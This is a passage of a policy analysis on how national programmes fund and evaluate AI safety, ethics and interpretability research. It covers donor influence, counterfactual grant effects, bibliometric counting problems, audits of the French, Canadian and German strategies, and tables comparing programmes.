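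The subjects most at risk are those that no donor wants to fund. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and foundations set up in 2023 with over $10m, has paid for work such as testing whether AI agents could help someone cause large-scale harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. This work is valuable, but it doesn't help someone refused a loan because of a small, old model's output. An institute that takes outside money for its popular subjects should move some of its core grant to the others. Otherwise the whole programme will shift towards the donors' interests, even if every award is fair.

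Critics also object to taxpayers funding work that companies would have to do anyway, since a developer needs to align its models before it can sell them for important tasks. One answer is that people outside the company bear much of the risk if a developer gets this wrong, and that published research is also available to its competitors and critics. This is persuasive for research on whether a model deceives people, but much less so for research that mainly makes one company's product cheaper to run.

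Defenders are right that there is no other source of access to closed models, and AISI could not buy the right to inspect OpenAI's newest model with any sum in its budget. But the government could have covered OpenAI's £5.6m itself without great difficulty, since that is about 8% of what AISI receives in a year.

OpenAI justified its grant by arguing that companies are well placed to do research that depends on frontier models, while independent researchers can do conceptual work as well or better. This accurately describes who has which resources, but following it as a plan would leave each company as the main inspector of its own newest models while outsiders worked on theory. A government negotiating with a would-be donor should first ask for supervised experiments on a recent model's activations, run on the company's own servers with software like NDIF's, because that access is more valuable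 than the money.

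## Measuring and comparing what national programmes produce

After funding research, a funder has to decide whether the results justified making it a priority. Officials usually start by counting papers, graduates and guidance documents. These counts are often accurate, but few national programmes report interpretability or ethics research separately, and counts can't show what researchers would have done without the money.

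### What researchers would have done anyway

Good researchers tend to find other funding when one funder turns them down. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with scientists who narrowly missed one. A grant worth about $1.7m led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, probably because many of the unsuccessful applicants continued their research with other funding. A funder that credited the grant with every paper the winners wrote would have overstated its effect many times over.

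A research priority might do more than an ordinary grant, since it is meant to change what people study rather than how many papers they write. There is some evidence from Canada, whose national strategy funds university research chairs administered by CIFAR. The federal innovation department's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (ISED, 2025) found that 42% of the chairs who answered a survey said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's support. Most said that its networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their work. These answers are useful, but chairs who hope to have their grants renewed may overstate the effect of the funding.

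AISI could get better evidence cheaply by following up the 41 applications that its Alignment Project shortlisted but didn't fund. In three years, it could check how many of those teams did the research anyway, and compare the highest-scoring of them with the lowest-scoring teams it funded. Any funder that keeps its reviewers' scores could do the same.

### What each kind of output can show

A paper shows that researchers did some work and, if it appeared at a good conference or in a good journal, that a few of their peers thought it sound. Citations show that other researchers noticed the work, though some cite it in order to reject it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the average article on AI safety had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article. This doesn't mean that safety research is better,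 because articles in a fast-growing field collect citations quickly when so many new authors are looking for work to cite. Legal scholars and philosophers publish more slowly and often in books, so a funder that ranked projects by citations would fund few of them.

A funder can check whether anyone has used the software and benchmarks it paid for. AISI has released a series of open-source tools, starting with its testing framework, Inspect, in April 2024. It has also published benchmarks, including one that measures whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when users ask. Download figures for such tools can overstate their use, because automated systems may install the same package thousands of times. Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models once most models pass them.

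A government may also credit its AI strategy with popular software that predates the strategy. *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, describes scikit-learn as the most widely used machine learning library in the world. The French strategy set aside €7.9m to develop it and related software. But researchers at Inria, the national computer science institute, released scikit-learn in 2010, eight years before France had an AI strategy.

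Guidance and standards are easy to count, and a funder can check whether anyone adopted them. Officials can also report who took part. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has contributors from India's IT ministry, the Chinese company Alibaba and the University of Oxford. This is good evidence that Singapore can bring rivals together, but it doesn't show whether any of them changed their research. To find out whether guidance like Project ExplAIn's worked, a regulator could collect loan refusal letters from the same banks before and after its publication, then ask readers whether they would know what to change before applying again.

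Trained people may be a programme's most lasting result, but officials tend to add together very different kinds of training. Canada's three national AI institutes trained between 37,000 and 47,000 people a year, including those who took online courses. Professors with CIFAR chairs supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24. Someone who watched an introductory video can be counted as "trained in AI" alongside someone who spent four years studying the internals of language models. A funder interested in interpretability would need to know each graduate's thesis subject and their job a few years later. If most graduates joined AI companies, the country might still have benefited, but probably not in the way the minister had described.

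Use by regulators or companies is the best evidence of value and the hardest to get. AISI lists three routes to impact: keeping governments informed, turning findings into international protocols, and acting as a technical partner to AI developers. Most work on the first and third is confidential, but companies occasionally confirm that they acted on it. In September 2025, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that some had led to engineering fixes. A dated statement from the organisation that made the changes is stronger evidence than a long list of meetings. An interpretability programme should be able to name a model that a developer retrained or delayed releasing because of what researchers found inside it.

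In ISED's survey, 27% of chairs said that policymakers or public programmes had applied their research. Among companies that worked with the institutes, 22% reported improvement in AI ethics and governance, while 64% reported improvement in developing models.

Governments can't yet measure whether AI systems in their countries have become fairer or easier to understand, though ideally they would do this instead of using all these measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

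### Counting problems

Many leading researchers work for more than one organisation. Doina Precup, for example, has held a CIFAR chair at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and a professorship at McGill University while leading Google DeepMind's team in the city. McGill, Mila, CIFAR and Google could each legitimately list the same paper in an annual report, so adding up their reports would count it four times.

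International co-authorship complicates comparisons between countries. ETO's *AI safety* counts an article for a country if at least one author works there, so an article by nine authors in the United States and one in Germany counts once for each country. The usual alternative is fractional counting, which would give the United States 0.9 of the article and Germany 0.1. Fractional counts add up to the total number of articles, but they give a country less credit for articles written with foreign co-authors, so a careful comparison gives both counts.

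A keyword search for "explainable" finds papers that barely discuss explanation and misses papers on probes and circuits that don't contain the word. More sophisticated classifiers make fewer mistakes, but interpretability is such a small part of AI research that even a low error rate can badly distort the count.

Suppose a country's researchers publish 100,000 AI papers, of which 2,000 are about interpretability. A classifier correctly identifies 90% of these, or 1,800, but also wrongly includes 2% of the other 98,000, or 1,960. The resulting count is 3,760, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of the papers counted are about something else. Anyone who publishes such a count should read a few hundred of the counted papers and report how many are about interpretability.

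Disagreement about what counts as AI research can be larger still. *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), from Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI, gives fewer than 40,000 publications for 2010 and more than 1.2 million for 2019, a thirtyfold rise. Stanford's 2024 AI Index gives about 88,000 for 2010 and 240,000 for 2022, a nearly threefold rise. A ministry calculating the share of AI research that concerns ethics would get very different answers depending on which source it used.

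Delay makes national programmes hard to evaluate. France announced its nine university AI clusters in November 2021, committed their money in November 2024 and planned to measure the first results in 2026. Most of the doctoral students the clusters hire will finish after that. Ministers have usually replaced a priority by the time a funder can judge it properly, and earlier evaluations mostly measure how quickly the funder ran the competition.

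AISI keeps some methods secret and left its research on dual-use science (work that could help or harm) out of its published agenda, so counts of its output are lower limits. They are also a poor guide to what its staff do. AISI has a team for model transparency and more staff working on related methods, but only about three of the nearly 100 posts listed on its blog between February 2024 and October 2026 concerned looking inside models or how well people will be able to oversee them. A topic's share of posts doesn't show its share of the budget either, because a single post might describe a year's research or announce a partnership.

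### Counts of safety, ethics and interpretability papers

ETO has the most useful public data by country. Its *Research Almanac*, updated in August 2026, covers English-language research. The figures below are for AI safety articles published from 2019 to 2024. The last column shows them divided by the country's population.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Articles per million people |
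|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 35 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 31 |

The United States leads in volume and citations, and China leads in growth. Germany almost matches the United States after adjusting for population. China's total would be higher if ETO included articles in Chinese.

These counts cover everything published in a country, so they don't measure what its government achieved. Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford University produced the most safety articles, according to ETO. If only highly cited articles are counted, Carnegie Mellon ranks first, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences enter the top ten. The US government spent about $20.4bn on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Dividing the country's safety articles by that sum would treat Google's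 research as a result of public spending and include military software in the cost of academic papers.

ETO's definition of AI safety is also broad. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the largest themes include explainable machine learning, data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. A country could therefore rank higher in the table through work on gender bias, which Britain's AI Security Institute has put outside its focus. Comparing countries on interpretability would require separating these themes first.

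In 2022, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya at Georgetown searched groups of papers that cite one another and found eight with a lot of research on interpretability, robustness or learning from human feedback. Citation links are a better guide than a keyword because researchers who work on the same problem tend to cite each other, whatever they call it. But a new line of work doesn't form a recognisable group until people have been citing it for a while.

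Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) has the closest thing to an international count of AI ethics research. It covers papers with keywords related to responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency, at six leading conferences. The total rose from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. Researchers in the United States contributed to 669 of the 2024 papers, those in China to 268 and those in Germany to 80. Germany's count was about an eighth of the American total, compared with more than a fifth in ETO's data. The two datasets cover different years and subjects, and German researchers may publish more outside the six conferences. Either way, Germany's measured position depends more on the choice of dataset than on any plausible change in its policy.

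*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three main machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest subject among them. Some of the rise may come from authors who now describe older kinds of work as safety, but relabelling is unlikely to explain a more than twenty-five-fold increase. ETO put safety at about 2% of all AI research up to 2023. The two figures are compatible because much of the growth came after 2023 and the top conferences are a small and unusual part of the field.

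Neither the conference analysis nor ETO's country tables give a breakdown by funder, so anyone who wants to find out what a national priority produced has to work from the funder's own records.

### France

The Cour des comptes had access to such records when it audited the first phase of the French strategy (2018–2022, €1.3bn) and the second (2023–2025, €1.1bn). Between March and May 2025 its auditors examined about twenty organisations and interviewed about fifty people. The organisations could reply before publication.

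The Cour des comptes found that officials had gradually stopped tracking the first phase's indicators without replacing them. It had pointed this out in an April 2023 evaluation and recommended shared objectives and measures, but the government acted on that recommendation only in 2024. Meanwhile, the government had started the second phase without evaluating the first, and by June 2025 it had paid out 35% of the money it had committed. The President announced a third phase in February 2025, nine months before the auditors published their report. Their recommendations included a thorough evaluation of the earlier phases.

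Without indicators from 2018, nobody can say confidently whether French research on trustworthy AI grew because of the strategy. The auditors praised French progress on trust, but their evidence was mostly that France had won European tenders for testing facilities, joined international networks and set up INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and security. These are real achievements in organising research, but the auditors cited no findings from that research. They also noted that the strategy had planned €36m for evaluating models and their security, including INESIA, but had committed none of it by June 2025. Measuring success by the number of institutes would therefore have counted INESIA before this budget line had funded any work.

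The auditors wrote only briefly about ethics, saying that helping people to understand the new ethical questions had not been a priority of the first phase. They did not assess the quality of French research on AI ethics, although one of the nine clusters, at Sorbonne University, received €35m and specialises partly in law, society and ethics.

The auditors came closest to measuring research output for PEPR IA, a programme that funds nine projects on subjects including trustworthy AI, low-energy systems, and the mathematics of AI. It had recruited 150 doctoral students, and conferences had accepted nearly 90 of its papers, two-thirds of them at leading venues. The auditors did not say how many of the papers were about trust. They noted that generative AI had not seemed a priority, despite wide consultation, when researchers planned the programme in late 2021.

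### Canada

Canada kept its indicators, and ISED could compare most of them with targets. ISED's evaluation covered November 2020 to March 2025, although the report is dated January 2025. The evaluators reviewed documents and programme data, ran or used five surveys, and did four case studies and 38 interviews.

| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications by the three institutes | 1,164 to 1,402 a year | 550 |
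| Graduates supervised by CIFAR chairs | 310 in 2023–24 | 160 by March 2026 |
| Collaborations on AI's effects on society | 14 to 25 a year | 2 a year |

Results this far above target mostly suggest that the targets were too low. The institutes could have cut their work on society by four-fifths to save money and still met them.

The third row is still the best official evidence on ethics-related research in either country's evaluation, because someone decided in advance to count that research. The evaluators credited the strategy with advancing AI ethics and safety, based mainly on what interviewees and survey respondents said, but didn't describe what the projects found. They didn't assess interpretability, and they mentioned explainability only in the glossary's definition of AI ethics.

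The evaluators' choice of interviewees was a larger weakness. Of the 38 people interviewed, six were managers in ISED, 14 were executives or board members of funded organisations, 15 were chairs or members of CIFAR's scientific advisory committee, and three sat on the committee for the national programme. All of them ran the strategy, advised it or received money from it, so it is not surprising that they agreed almost unanimously on the need for public funding. The surveys had a similar problem, because only 20% of the companies that worked with Amii, the institute in Edmonton, replied, and satisfied companies were probably more likely to do so. The evaluators acknowledged that other federal programmes made it hard to isolate the strategy's effect, and tried to address this by asking stakeholders about it.

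Both countries also cite international rankings. France says it came third in the world in 2023 on Stanford's index of national AI strength, and Canada reports third place for the same period. Both can be right, because the index has 42 indicators and France was citing its position on research, training and infrastructure. Neither ranking shows whether lenders can now explain their decisions.

An evaluator could fill most of these gaps in a few weeks. Two readers could classify a random sample of 100 of the Canadian institutes' papers by subject. If ten were about interpretability, the true share would probably lie between 5% and 18%, a rough but useful estimate. Outside experts could then judge ten papers that the institutes chose as their best.

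### Germany

In 2022, after expert reviews, Germany's federal and state governments gave permanent funding to five university-based AI competence centres. In its 2023 evaluation, the Cour des comptes compared this favourably with France's four-year grants, which it thought too short.

A decision to fund a centre permanently is a judgment on the whole centre, so it gives little information about particular subjects. BIFOLD in Berlin, one of the five, is well known for explaining neural networks. Its co-director, Klaus-Robert Müller, helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the parts of the input that contributed to it. But he and his colleagues published the method in 2015, three years before Germany's AI strategy. The government was probably right to support people with that record, but it can't count the earlier work as a result of its priority.

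### One comparison, several rankings

Three programmes have published enough to compare: the Canadian institutes with their CIFAR chairs, France's PEPR IA, and NDIF, the American service for experimenting on large open models.

Canada's strategy provides C$208m for CIFAR over ten years and C$60m for the institutes over five, together C$32.8m (about €22.5m) a year. PEPR IA had paid out €25m in the 21 months to June 2025. NSF has committed $6.2m (about €5.6m) to NDIF, and researchers used the service for 32 papers in the roughly two years to spring 2026.

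| Measure | Canada | PEPR IA | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 1,164–1,402 | About 50 | About 16 |
| Papers per €1m | 52–62 | 3.6 | About 6 |
| Interpretability papers per €1m | Not reported | Not reported | About 6 |
| Graduates or new doctoral students per €1m | 14 | 6 | Not reported |
| Projects on society a year | 14–25 | Not reported | None reported |

Canada produced the most papers, followed by France and then NDIF. Adjusting for funding moves NDIF ahead of France. NDIF is the only one of the three that can show it produced interpretability research, since nearly everyone who uses its service does so to study a model's internals. Canada is the only one with a record of work about society.

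Canada leads on papers mostly because of how they are counted. Its figure includes everything that members of the institutes published, though universities paid most of the members' salaries and about half of the institutes' own revenue came from other sources. The French figure includes only papers credited to the programme. PEPR IA involves 150 established researchers. If each published three papers a year across all subjects, and France counted them all, it would have nearly 800 papers, or about 32 per €1m. NDIF's figure is also inflated, because other funders paid the researchers who wrote its 32 papers.

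The choice of budget matters nearly as much. PEPR IA produced 3.6 papers per €1m based on the €25m that France had paid, but 1.5 based on the €61.5m it had committed. Both sums are correct. Most of the doctoral students had also barely started. If each eventually publishes two papers, and the programme spends its full €73m, it will have produced about five papers per €1m, close to NDIF's current figure.

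A government could therefore rank either Canada or NDIF first, and France either second or last, depending on the measure it chose. The safest protection against this is to choose the measures before distributing the money, and to include at least one that the programme could fail.

### National programmes by approach

The table groups programmes by their main justification, though most have several. Programmes' approaches also change faster than the measures used to evaluate them. The first pillar of ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, while the evaluation of the previous strategy dealt largely with commercial use, so the next evaluation will need new measures.

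| Approach | Programme | Main instrument | Documented output | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | UK: AISI | Government laboratory and grants | Open-source tools, benchmarks, tests of named models; 60 alignment projects funded | Some work is secret; no breakdown for interpretability |
| Security | US: DARPA | Programmes with an end date | Explainable AI: user studies with about 12,700 people. AI Forge: 15 research challenges | No research results from AI Forge by October 2026 |
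| Security | Singapore: AI Safety Institute | International agreement on research | *Singapore Consensus 2026* | Effect on what contributors fund or study |
| Industrial use | Canada: national institutes and chairs | Long-term funding for people and institutes | 1,164–1,402 papers a year; 14–25 collaborations a year on society | Share of papers on interpretability or ethics |
| Industrial use | France: university AI clusters | Competitive grants with company money | Nine clusters chosen | First results due in 2026 |
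| Industrial use | India: safe and trusted AI | Calls with narrow themes | 13 projects chosen in two rounds | What the projects produced |
| Rights and society | UK: Project ExplAIn | Official guidance | Guidance in use since 2020 | Whether people receive better explanations |
| Rights and society | US: TRAILS | University institute with seed grants | 25 seed grants and 11 smaller awards | What affected people changed |
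| Rights and society | Norway: AI centres | Centres with compulsory research on society | Six centres chosen in 2025 | Too recent to judge |
| Basic science | France: PEPR IA | Project grants | Nearly 90 papers; 150 doctoral students | Share of papers on trustworthy AI |
| Basic science | US: NDIF | Shared computing service | 32 papers by spring 2026 | What researchers would have done without it |
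| Basic science | Germany: competence centres | Permanent funding | 2,588 AI safety articles nationally, 2019–2024 | How many came from the centres |
| Basic science | China: plan for explainable methods | Many grants on one problem | 6,772 AI safety articles nationally, 2019–2024 | How many came from the plan; articles in Chinese |
| Basic science | Japan: National Institute of Informatics | Open national model | A model with 172 billion parameters, with its training data | How many ethics researchers use it |
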